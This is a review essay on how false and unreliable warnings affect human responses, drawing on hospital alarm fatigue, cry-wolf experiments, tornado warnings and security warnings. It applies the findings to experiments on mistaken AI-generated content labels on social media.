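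A single experiment can easily confound these explanations. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018), 30 nurses and nursing assistants cared for mannequins in a simulator. Half faced 18 alarms under default settings. The other half faced 11, because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action. The group with fewer alarms reported a lower workload and answered 86.7% of its alarms, compared with 68.9% in the default group.

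The change both reduced the number of alarms and raised the share that needed action from 44% to 73%, so the result cannot show whether staff had ignored alarms because they distrusted them, had become dulled to them or lacked time. It may not show better care either. The default group answered about 12.4 alarms each and the other group about 9.5, and both groups had eight alarms each that needed action. If everyone answered all eight, the default group skipped only alarms that needed no action.

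### When hospitals changed their alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made alarm safety a national goal in 2014. By then some hospitals had begun to change their settings and equipment. The 2016 review lists eight trials of such changes. In one, staff replaced ECG electrodes every day, and alarms per bed fell by 46%. In another, a children's ward combined daily electrode changes with wider alarm limits, alarm delays and earlier removal of monitors from children who no longer needed them, and alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day.

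Only two of the eight trials were randomised, and one of them found a drawback to wider limits. In a recovery room, Rheineck-Leyssius's team compared an alarm limit of 85% blood oxygen with the usual 90%. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms, but genuine low oxygen lasting more than a minute became more common (6% compared with 2%), presumably because staff learned of it later. The team also calculated that delaying alarms by 15 seconds would have removed about as many as the lower limit did, but staff would have detected sudden, severe drops later.

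Another hospital seemed to avoid this problem. It monitored the oxygen levels of every patient on a ward, with wide alarm limits and delays that kept alarms to four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. But the hospital introduced continuous monitoring at the same time as the limits and delays, so the improvement may have come from watching more patients rather than from interrupting nurses less.

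Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, describe a pilot project in which reducing alarms did not change how nurses felt about them. A 20-bed heart and transplant unit in the south-west of the United States changed 17 alarm settings. It switched off ten kinds of alarm, delayed the low-oxygen alarm, and made minor alarms quieter and urgent ones louder. Educators also retrained all the nurses. Over ten weeks, alarms fell by a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day. Yet of the 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after, no more than six changed their view on any question, and half still wanted more training.

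Nurses may have felt no better about alarms because most of the reduction came from switching off alarms for minor irregular heartbeats. Blood pressure alarms, already the most frequent, fell only from 38 to 34 per patient per day, and oxygen alarms did not fall at all. Nurses still heard or saw an alarm about every 24 minutes for each patient. The unit had also moved into a new building and begun using new monitors less than three months earlier, and nurses' complaints were partly about how hard the monitors were to use. Sowan and colleagues did not measure response times, so nurses may have responded faster even though their attitudes did not improve.

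Training sometimes changes behaviour a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the share of alarms that intensive care nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received a manual. An effective response meant checking the alarm and either dealing with its cause or telling a doctor. Many of the remaining alarms may not have needed such a response.

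In US national surveys cited in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020), 81% of nurses thought nuisance alarms were too frequent in 2006, 76% in 2011 and 87% in 2016. Different people answered each survey, so the rise may not be real, but the results showed no improvement two years after the Joint Commission set its goal.

### Doubts about alarm fatigue itself

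Researchers still disagree about what alarm fatigue is. Michels and colleagues reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave no full definition. They propose a definition in which repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms leads to overload, strain and reduced response. Because this definition includes the cause, someone who sees a nurse ignore an alarm cannot call it alarm fatigue without knowing that earlier alarms were the reason.

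There is also no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue. Michels and colleagues counted 27 methods in the publications they reviewed, but they counted one questionnaire nine times because nine studies used it. Questionnaires made up 16 of the 27, and only six were direct observations or measurements.

Even a careful questionnaire about alarm fatigue can partly measure how well a ward is run. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues, 2025) used one developed at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The 59 nurses in Munich who answered all its questions scored an average of 17.7 out of 36. Five of its nine statements concern effects on the respondent, such as lost concentration. The other four concern the ward, such as whether it regularly updates its alarm instructions, and they contributed more than two-fifths of the average score. A nurse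 who answers every alarm at once could therefore get a fairly high score on a badly run ward. Answers to these four statements were also inconsistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.53, where 0.70 is the usual minimum.

Hohenwallner and colleagues found no significant difference between nurses with more and less experience, but only six nurses in that comparison had a year or less, too few to show that experience makes no difference.

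Some researchers infer fatigue from alarm data alone. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (2023) conclude that fatigue was notable in their Finnish operating rooms. Their evidence is that monitors produced 11.7 alarms per patient and staff silenced or acknowledged only 19% of them. But they also say that nobody has established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, and 28% of the alarms ended within ten seconds, so staff may have seen no reason to touch those.

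Staff who have given up on a warning system may not feel tired of it. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some hospital staff said they felt less fatigue from useless computer alerts. One did not rely on the alerts and said, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A questionnaire would record this person as coping well, although they would probably ignore an important alert.

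*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 articles published since 2015, including them regardless of quality. It reports that 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The figure appears to come from a 2020 review by Lewandowska and colleagues, where 93% of nurses in one survey said only that alarm fatigue may have this effect, which is an opinion about a risk rather than a report of what nurses did.

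*Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*, another 2026 study, surveyed intensive care nurses only once, so it cannot show whether alarms exhaust nurses or whether exhausted nurses find alarms harder to bear.

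## How people respond to unreliable warnings elsewhere

Hospital wards with many false alarms often have sicker patients and busier nurses too, so researchers struggle to tell which of these slows the response to alarms. In a laboratory, they can choose how many warnings are false and keep the rest of the job the same. In most of these experiments, students watched a simulated machine while doing a second task, and researchers recorded what they did when an alarm went off. People usually responded less when more of the alarms were false. The number of false alarms needed to produce this effect differs between experiments, and some field studies have not found it at all.

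### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a long series of experiments on the cry-wolf effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them with another. They showed less fear the second time. In one version, three successive warnings came before the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, although the instructions let them wait. People seem to decide quickly whether to take a warning seriously.

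People have a strong reason to heed a warning if ignoring it means getting a shock, but later experiments mostly used milder stakes. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, sounded alarms while 138 students worked on a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering, for example, roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered either all the alarms or none. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, appears to describe the same experiment and adds that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task changed response rates only modestly.

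Matching, or answering alarms at the rate at which they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a student who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% is right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 25% are true, a student who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time, and one who matches is again right about 62.5% of the time.

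People should aim to be right as often as possible only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Suppose ignoring a true alarm does harm M and acting on a false one does harm C. Acting is worthwhile when the probability p that the alarm is true satisfies pM > (1 − p)C, which means p must exceed C/(C + M). If missing a fire is nine times as harmful as a pointless evacuation, people should leave whenever an alarm has more than a 10% chance of being true. With AI labels, the harm falls on different people, since a viewer who wrongly believes a label on a genuine photograph loses little while the photographer loses a good deal.

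In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) gave participants bonuses and penalties based on their accuracy on a tracking task and how quickly they responded to warnings. People responded fast when most warnings were true and usually slowly when few were. In between, response times formed separate fast and slow clusters, so people were apparently switching between two strategies. These strategies were close to the best possible for the payments on offer. According to a summary of the results in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most responses were fast when at least 39% of warnings were true, and most were slow when 25% were.

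Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments with 256 students, who played operators of a chemical plant and had five seconds to decide whether to rework each container of product. A quality control system showed a red light if it detected a fault and a green light if it didn't. It always flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the sound ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from about 5% to about 82%, which raised the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%. Users can therefore treat the same detector very differently depending on how common faults are.

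In the first experiment, students could not check whether an alarm was true. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, most students answered nearly all of them. When 10% were true, students answered only 16% by the second half of the test. Individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered essentially all of them. Those who answered some usually answered a larger share of alarms than the share that were true. Where half the alarms were true, for example, they answered 66%.

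The share of true alarms below which people stop responding varies. It was between 25% and 39% in Getty's experiment and nearer 50% in Manzey's, and individuals differed a lot within each experiment. These studies also made it unusually easy to learn how reliable the alarms were. Manzey's students practised on 100 containers, heard a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of how often the system was right and wrong.

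### What people do when no warning appears

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer proposed that trust in a warning system consists of compliance, which is acting when a warning appears, and reliance, which is feeling safe when none does. With AI labels, a viewer complies by treating a labelled picture as AI-generated and relies by treating an unlabelled picture as genuine.

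In theory, false positives should reduce compliance because they lower the share of warnings that are true, while misses should reduce reliance because they lower the share of silences that are correct. Someone who knows that a smoke detector often goes off when there is no fire, but has never missed one, should distrust the alarm and still trust its silence. Meyer's participants only partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, and kept responding to uninformative ones throughout the experiment. They found these especially hard to ignore when the display combined the warning with the information they were judging.

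Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance (responding to an alarm) and misses reduce only reliance (trusting the aid when it is silent). They published this technical report as a journal article the next year. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key if it went out of range, as it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The other three had an automatic aid that spoke when it detected an out-of-range reading, and the researchers told them whether it was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The table shows the aids' errors and how well each group detected out-of-range readings, measured as d′.

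| Group | True alerts | False alerts | Missed failures | Response time after a true alert | Detection (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| False alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| Misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

(The time for the group without an aid is their response time to the same failures.) As the theory predicts, misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed most failures still responded to its rare alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid. False alarms reduced compliance so much that students did worse with the aid than with none. These students still agreed with 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones, but they took much longer to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first.

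False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory does not predict. This aid never missed a failure, so when it was silent the students could safely have concentrated on the joystick. But before any alert or failure, their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 for the group whose aid missed failures and 131 or less for the other two groups. The difference between the false-alarm and miss groups could be chance, but the false-alarm group was clearly worse than the group with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so damage trust in the whole system, or that frequent alerts are distracting.

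This experiment was small, with about eight students in each group, and the evidence since then is mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* as one of several studies in which false alarms affected both reliance and compliance. Manzey's group found no spillover in its own experiments. When students could check the containers, those for whom 90% of alarms were false almost never checked a green light, because only 2% of green lights were wrong. When 7% of green lights were wrong, students checked about 40% of them. Reliance therefore fell sharply with a few misses but barely changed with many false alarms. However, Manzey's experiments were not designed to detect spillover, and counting mouse clicks would miss small shifts of attention that Dixon's tracking task could pick up.

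Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), which shares a researcher with that work, reports contrary evidence. Alerts that gave four false alarms for every miss still improved accuracy and performance on a second task, while miss-prone systems appeared harmful. The results probably differ because of how often the systems were wrong and how hard the raw information was to read. Neither result is enough for a platform to decide which error to prefer, since that also depends on the harm each error does outside the laboratory.

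### Tornadoes, sirens and air traffic

Tornado warnings involve much higher stakes than experiments do, and about three-quarters of American ones are false alarms. The share of warnings that no tornado follows is called the false-alarm ratio, and it is the equivalent of the wrong-label share. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios. After adjusting for other influences, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

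Casualties matter most, and the result held when the false-alarm ratio was calculated over different areas and periods. But it does not show what people did when they heard a warning. Places with more false alarms could differ in ways the statistics did not capture, such as how hard their storms are to forecast or see coming.

Surveys on tornado warnings disagree. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to say they would take shelter. They might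 not do so in practice, though, and some of them may pay more attention to the weather.

In both surveys, people's beliefs about how often warnings are false had no relation to the actual rate in their county. Residents of the southeast thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. This makes a simple cry-wolf explanation of the casualty figures less plausible, because people who do not know that their warnings are often false have no obvious reason to distrust them. A few memorable false alarms may still change what people do without changing their survey estimates.

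Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, in Washington state, where a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has sounded by mistake several times. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". Another drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded. These are only two people, but they differed in a similar way to Manzey's students, some of whom ignored nearly every alarm while others answered all of them.

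Air traffic controllers are a contrast because they are professionals with a constant view of the situation. Their computers warn them when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, and many of these alerts are false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined nearly 500 alerts from five American control centres in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* and classed 45% as false. Controllers ignored more alerts at centres with more false ones, but showed no sign of ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. They had often started to change an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. They evidently used their radar screens to judge which alerts to act on, much as the Philadelphia nurses used what they knew about each child.

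### Correct warnings that people stop seeing

People can become less responsive to repeated warnings even when the warnings have never been wrong. Psychologists call this habituation, and in hospital studies it was hard to separate from distrust. Computer security is a good place to study it because people see similar-looking warnings for years.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they looked at security warnings on each day of a working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and only partly recovered overnight. The experiment gave participants no evidence that any warning was false, so distrust cannot explain the decline. Attention declined much less for warnings whose appearance changed each time they were shown.

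The researchers then followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about what each app would be allowed to do. People heeded the warnings less and less. Here too, the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings varied in appearance. The warnings described the apps' permissions accurately, but people may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored them.

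People still heed some familiar security warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by the browsers Chrome and Firefox. People continued past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and phishing. They continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but only 33% of Firefox's. Certificate warnings often come from harmless mistakes by the site's owner, so users have good reason to trust them less. The gap between the browsers has more to do with design, since Firefox made it harder to continue and could remember a user's decision to continue.

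Viewers could therefore still overlook correct labels even if a platform eliminated every wrong one. Raising the threshold would help a little if it reduced the number of labels, but changing how the labels look might do more. Changing their appearance too often can make them harder to recognise as AI labels, which viewers must do before they can heed them. The phone experiment did not measure this effect.

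### Warnings that accuse someone

Unlike a fire alarm, an AI label on a picture that somebody posted as a photograph implies that the person deceived the audience. People may resist such a warning whether or not they have seen false ones.

The closest evidence comes from lie detection. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge short accounts of events such as a car accident or a missed deadline at work, some of which contained lies. Beside each account was a score from a fictitious AI lie detector, ranging from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth". The researchers told half the participants that the detector was 54% accurate, about as good as guessing, and the other half that it was 89% accurate. They made its verdicts correct at matching rates. Participants gave their own verdicts on the same scale. The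 final sample was 373 people, who judged ten accounts each.

On a 100-point scale, participants moved 19.4 points towards "truth" when the AI had called an account a lie, but only 5.3 points towards "lie" when it had called one true. They moved further from the weak detector's accusations (21.8 points) than from the accurate detector's (17.0). They also moved further from more confident accusations, although the researchers had expected confidence to make people more willing to follow an accurate detector.

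Some of the growth in the gap between person and AI as the AI became more confident in a "lie" verdict comes from the scale, since a person who is unsure and answers near the middle will be further from an extreme score than from a moderate one. But that applies equally to "truth" verdicts, and there the gap did not grow with confidence, so participants were resisting accusations in particular. They did not reject them outright. The AI's scores for supposed lies would have averaged around 25 out of 100, so participants ended up at about 44, still slightly on the side of "lie".

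Resisting the accurate detector made participants' judgements worse. The detector alone had an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing, while participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the weak detector they scored 0.57, about the same as the 0.54 it achieved alone. Loconte and colleagues think people assume others are honest until they have a good reason not to, and are aware of the social consequences of a false accusation. Participants who believed they were better judges than the AI also departed further from its scores.

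Participants had no money at stake, and nothing would happen to anyone they judged to be lying. The role of the detector's accuracy is also less certain than the other findings. Its effect on how people reacted to confident accusations disappeared when the researchers included the 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks. People also responded differently to accusations in an earlier study by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), which Loconte and colleagues discuss. Participants in that study were less willing to accuse others without an algorithm's support, and those who chose to see its predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than those who saw them automatically.

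Even so, the experiment suggests that people may ignore labels for reasons other than earlier mistakes. Participants discounted the detector's accusations without having learned over many trials that it gave false alarms. The experiment also suggests that a label saying "98% likely to be AI-generated" may persuade viewers less than its makers hope. How far this carries over to AI labels depends on the picture, since labeling a friend's holiday photograph amounts to an accusation and labeling openly generated fantasy art does not.

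### When false alarms reduce response

People can adjust to false alarms only if they find out that the alarms were false. Dixon's students saw the screen flash green or red after every trial, and Manzey's heard the buzzer. Residents of tornado country get much poorer feedback, and their beliefs about the warnings have little to do with the warnings' record. Viewers of AI labels probably get poor feedback too. A photographer knows when the label on their own picture is wrong, but most people who scroll past it never find out. Viewers' trust may depend less on the share of labels that are wrong than on a few mistakes that become news, such as the label on Pete Souza's basketball picture.

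When students could check alarms in Manzey's second experiment, the cry-wolf effect almost vanished. They could open a menu to see accurate data on a container, though this took about eight seconds and kept them from their other task. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked nearly all of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. When 70% of alarms were true, they trusted more alarms without checking, and only 82% of their decisions were correct.

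As a result, students did less of the other task, completing about 61 orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment, where half or fewer of the alarms were true. They also checked more than strict calculation would justify. Most accepted a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm but not a 10% risk of ignoring a true one, though both mistakes lost them the same number of points.

Making each check take longer did not deter the students much. When the researchers nearly doubled the time, to about 14 seconds, only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Having more tasks to do at once had a stronger effect. When students had to handle a third task, those for whom 90% of alarms were false ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%.

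Social media viewers can rarely check whether a label is right. They have no menu with the right answer, and people do little better than chance at recognising difficult AI portraits by eye. They are also scrolling, and can always move on to something else. Their situation is closer to the first experiment, where nearly half the students facing unreliable alarms ignored almost all of them, than to the second. The air traffic controllers had other evidence in front of them throughout, so we can infer little about viewers from their good record under many false alerts.

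It also matters whether people can see why a false alarm happened. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, Lees and Lee (2007) tested drivers in a simulator with a collision warning system. Some drivers got false alarms with no visible cause. Others got unnecessary alarms, triggered by something real on the road that posed no danger, so drivers could understand the cause. The false alarms reduced drivers' trust and their response to later warnings, while the unnecessary alarms increased both, perhaps because they showed that the system was working.

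A nuisance label, such as one triggered by an AI dust-removal tool, resembles an unnecessary alarm, because it responds to something that did happen. But the viewer sees only a photograph of an ordinary street labeled "AI info", which looks like an alarm with no cause. Viewers would forgive the label more easily if it said that AI had removed a speck of dust, though they would then see how little they needed to know this.

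Explaining a mistake afterwards may also help. A chapter of Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* covers attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused a false alarm, and the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism about the message and its source. A platform can do this only for labels it knows to be wrong, and the explanation would have to reach the people who saw the label as well as the person who complained.

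## What wrong AI labels do to viewers

In most alarm experiments, people learned from a buzzer or a flash which warnings had been false. Experiments on AI labels usually leave people to judge for themselves whether a label is wrong, which is closer to what happens on social media. These experiments are short and their effects are small, but they are the most direct evidence on what viewers do with a wrong label.

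### An experiment with wrong labels

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union the same 24 simulated social media posts, each a picture with a caption. Half the pictures were human-made and half were AI-generated, and in each half six captions made a true claim and six a false one. One false caption, on an AI-generated picture, claimed that a mob of migrants had stormed a hospital in Birmingham. Participants said whether they believed each claim and how confident they were.

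The researchers assigned people at random to three groups. The first saw no labels. The second saw the label "AI-Generated" on all 12 AI images and nothing else. The third saw the label on four human-made pictures, while four AI images lacked it. These errors affected a third of the posts, and a third of the 12 labels this group saw were wrong. The researchers told the second and third groups that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated.

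Half the AI images illustrated true claims, so a label gave no information about whether a claim was true, but participants treated it as a clue anyway. The table shows how the labels changed the share of claims that participants judged correctly.

| Type of post | Groups with labels, compared with no labels | Group with some wrong labels, compared with all correct |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Higher | Lower |
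| True claim, AI image | Lower | Higher |
| False claim, human-made image | Lower | No clear difference (p = 0.26) |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear difference (p = 0.74) | No clear difference (p = 0.18) |

Participants recognised false claims illustrated with AI images as false 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time without one. Labels also made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images. People in the groups with labels believed more false claims illustrated with genuine pictures, probably because they took the missing label as reassurance.

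Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The average d′, a measure of this ability, was 0.47 in the group without labels and 0.41 in the two groups with labels, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Someone with no bias towards either answer would judge about 59% of claims correctly at a d′ of 0.47 and 58% at 0.41. Labels did not change how confident people were.

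People who disbelieve labelled posts may be right more often in a real feed than they were in this study. The researchers could not find enough true claims illustrated with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. Fact-checkers mostly pick doubtful posts, so their sites are not a guide to how rare such true posts are. But if most realistic AI images in the news illustrate false claims, people who distrust labelled posts will usually be right.

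Participants kept following the labels when some were wrong. When four AI images had no label, participants believed more of the claims those images illustrated, whether the claims were true or false. The two groups with labels did not differ significantly in d′ (p > 0.63).

The evidence on false positives is weaker. Labelling four human-made pictures lowered belief in the claims they illustrated, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest there were too few trials. That cannot be the whole explanation, because each person also saw only four unlabelled AI images, and the difference for those was clear. Perhaps genuine news photographs are convincing enough to offset a label, or some people had already seen the pictures.

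### Viewers did not notice which labels were wrong

After rating the posts, people in the two groups with labels said whether they thought any human-made images had been wrongly labelled as AI. Of those who had seen four such errors, 52.8% said yes, compared with 48.9% of those who had seen none. With about 450 people in each group, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. Similarly, 72% of people who had seen unlabelled AI images thought there had been some, compared with 67.3% of those who had seen none.

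The researchers acknowledge that the question may have suggested to people that there were errors. But both groups answered the same question, and people who had seen wrong labels should still have said yes much more often than those who hadn't. As a test of whether someone had seen wrong labels, the answers have a d′ of about 0.1, close to guessing.

Most participants nevertheless expected users to lose trust in the labels if they learned of such errors, even rare ones. In the researchers' earlier focus groups with 18 people, many also said they would lose confidence if they saw wrong labels, and one insisted that "there has to be like zero error". Others could accept occasional mistakes, some because they already doubted what they saw on social media.

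These findings are compatible because people expect to lose trust over errors they notice, and participants mostly did not notice the wrong labels. About half suspected wrong labels whether or not there were any. A platform that removed every false positive would therefore probably not convince that half that its labels were accurate. If a third of its labels were wrong, it might not lose many more people's trust, at least at first.

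A few people in the focus groups said they would lose trust faster if an obviously AI-generated picture had no label. Viewers can spot that error by eye, but they can usually spot a false positive only if they know where the picture came from. Some participants thought wrong labels on genuine pictures were less serious, since other photographs of the same event would expose the mistake. One group disagreed about historic photographs, where a wrong label might lead people to doubt events such as the Holocaust.

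In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) looked for reactions to wrong labels that people might not report. They recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people viewing real and AI-generated faces that were labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human" or unlabelled. Wrongly labelled faces produced a larger P3, a brain response linked to re-evaluating something, than unlabelled faces. But real and AI-generated faces produced the same brain responses overall, and the researchers concluded that a face gives viewers little basis for rejecting a wrong label.

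Even without knowing where a face came from, viewers could probably sense that a label was wrong because the AI-generated faces were unusually recognisable. The researchers had kept only faces that an earlier group of 169 people classified with high agreement, as they wanted AI faces that people consistently recognised as synthetic. Wrong labels would be harder to notice on more convincing pictures. The researchers also used unlabelled faces as the comparison, so part of the response may come from seeing any label at all.

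### Human writing with an AI label

Clearer evidence that a false positive lowers belief in human work exists, but it comes from text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 news headlines each. Half the headlines were true. People had written half of the 16, and ChatGPT had written the rest from the same articles. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they were to share them, on a six-point scale.

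In one of the five groups, the researchers labelled four of the eight human-written headlines and four of the eight AI-written ones as AI-generated, so the labels gave no information about which headlines were AI-written. They still lowered people's ratings. Labelled human-written headlines scored 0.12 points lower than unlabelled ones in the same group, 0.18 lower than human-written headlines in a group that saw no labels, and 0.20 lower than those in a group whose labels were all correct. For AI-written headlines, the uninformative labels lowered ratings by 0.20 points and the correct labels lowered them by 0.17.

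By contrast, nearly half of Manzey's students with unreliable alarms ignored almost all of them. Altay and Gilardi's participants had no buzzer to tell them when they were wrong, and they saw only 16 headlines, which gave them little opportunity to learn that the labels were uninformative. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the comparison fits the idea that people discount unreliable warnings only when they find out that they are unreliable.

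Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered accuracy and sharing ratings by 2% to 4% of the scale, about equally for true and false headlines. Averaged over the two ratings, labelling false headlines as "false" had more than three times that effect.

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, helps explain why the AI label lowers ratings. The label had no significant effect when the researchers explained that "AI-generated" meant AI had improved the style of a journalist's article, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they said that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, ratings fell by about as much as when they gave no explanation. People evidently assume that the label means full automation. If viewers read picture labels the same way, they will think a photographer who removed a speck of dust with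 AI generated the whole scene.

Most of these participants came from paid survey panels. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, avoided this weakness by surveying a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Participants read a news article about universal basic income, which for half of them ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range, which is close to Altay and Gilardi's result. It also reduced interest in the policy but did not change support for it or general concern about misinformation.

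### False warnings on true news

Researchers have studied mistaken misinformation labels, which wrongly tell people that a story is false or disputed, for longer than mistaken AI labels. Altay and Gilardi cite Freeze and colleagues (2021), who found that people believed true news articles less when a label wrongly called them inaccurate. This is called the tainted truth effect, a term from research on eyewitnesses, who can overcorrect for a warning about misinformation and reject things that really happened. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite similar results from Hameleers and Marquart, who studied misinformation labels applied maliciously to authentic content.

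General warnings can also make people doubt true, unlabeled content. According to research that Altay and Gilardi review, common measures against misinformation can reduce belief in true news, and telling people about deepfakes makes them more likely to think real videos are fake. Their own participants, however, trusted news and journalists about as much whether or not they had seen AI labels.

Falsely accusing someone of lying should do more damage than falsely saying they used AI. The proposal to warn viewers about deception, instead of describing how a picture was made, could therefore make false positives more harmful. Altay and Gilardi's comparison suggests that the difference could be large, but they put "false" labels only on false headlines, so they did not measure the harm of wrongly labelling a true one. The difference may be much smaller with other wordings. In a German experiment,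 Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan's *Implied Authenticity Effect?* found that "Misleading" and "AI-generated" lowered belief in AI images almost equally. However, both labels came with a note that the post contained AI-generated media, so participants received nearly the same message.

### Pictures without a label

The same experiment tested whether labels on some pictures make people trust the others more, which the researchers call the implied authenticity effect. The idea is modeled on the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020. When some false headlines had warnings, people found the headlines without warnings more believable. In the alarm studies' terms, both effects concern reliance, or feeling safe when no warning appears.

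Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 12 Instagram-style posts to 877 German Instagram users. Six used real news photographs and six used pictures that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels, and the other two saw a label on three of the six AI pictures. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place. Labelling an AI picture lowered its rating by about 0.09 when the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. This is a larger drop than in the headline experiments, perhaps because the use of AI is better evidence of whether a pictured event happened than of whether a headline is true.

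Ratings of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations) after people had seen labels, about a fifth of the size of the direct effect. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, which was not. The study was too small to show whether the rise really differed between the two kinds of picture. More trust in real photographs is harmless in itself, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that it also made people believe false captions attached to them.

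Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines. Their second experiment estimated a rise of 0.04 on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The top of that interval is about 2% of the scale, and Pawelczyk's rise was 1.9%, so the two results do not conflict. The effect may exist in both settings but be too small for the headline experiment to detect.

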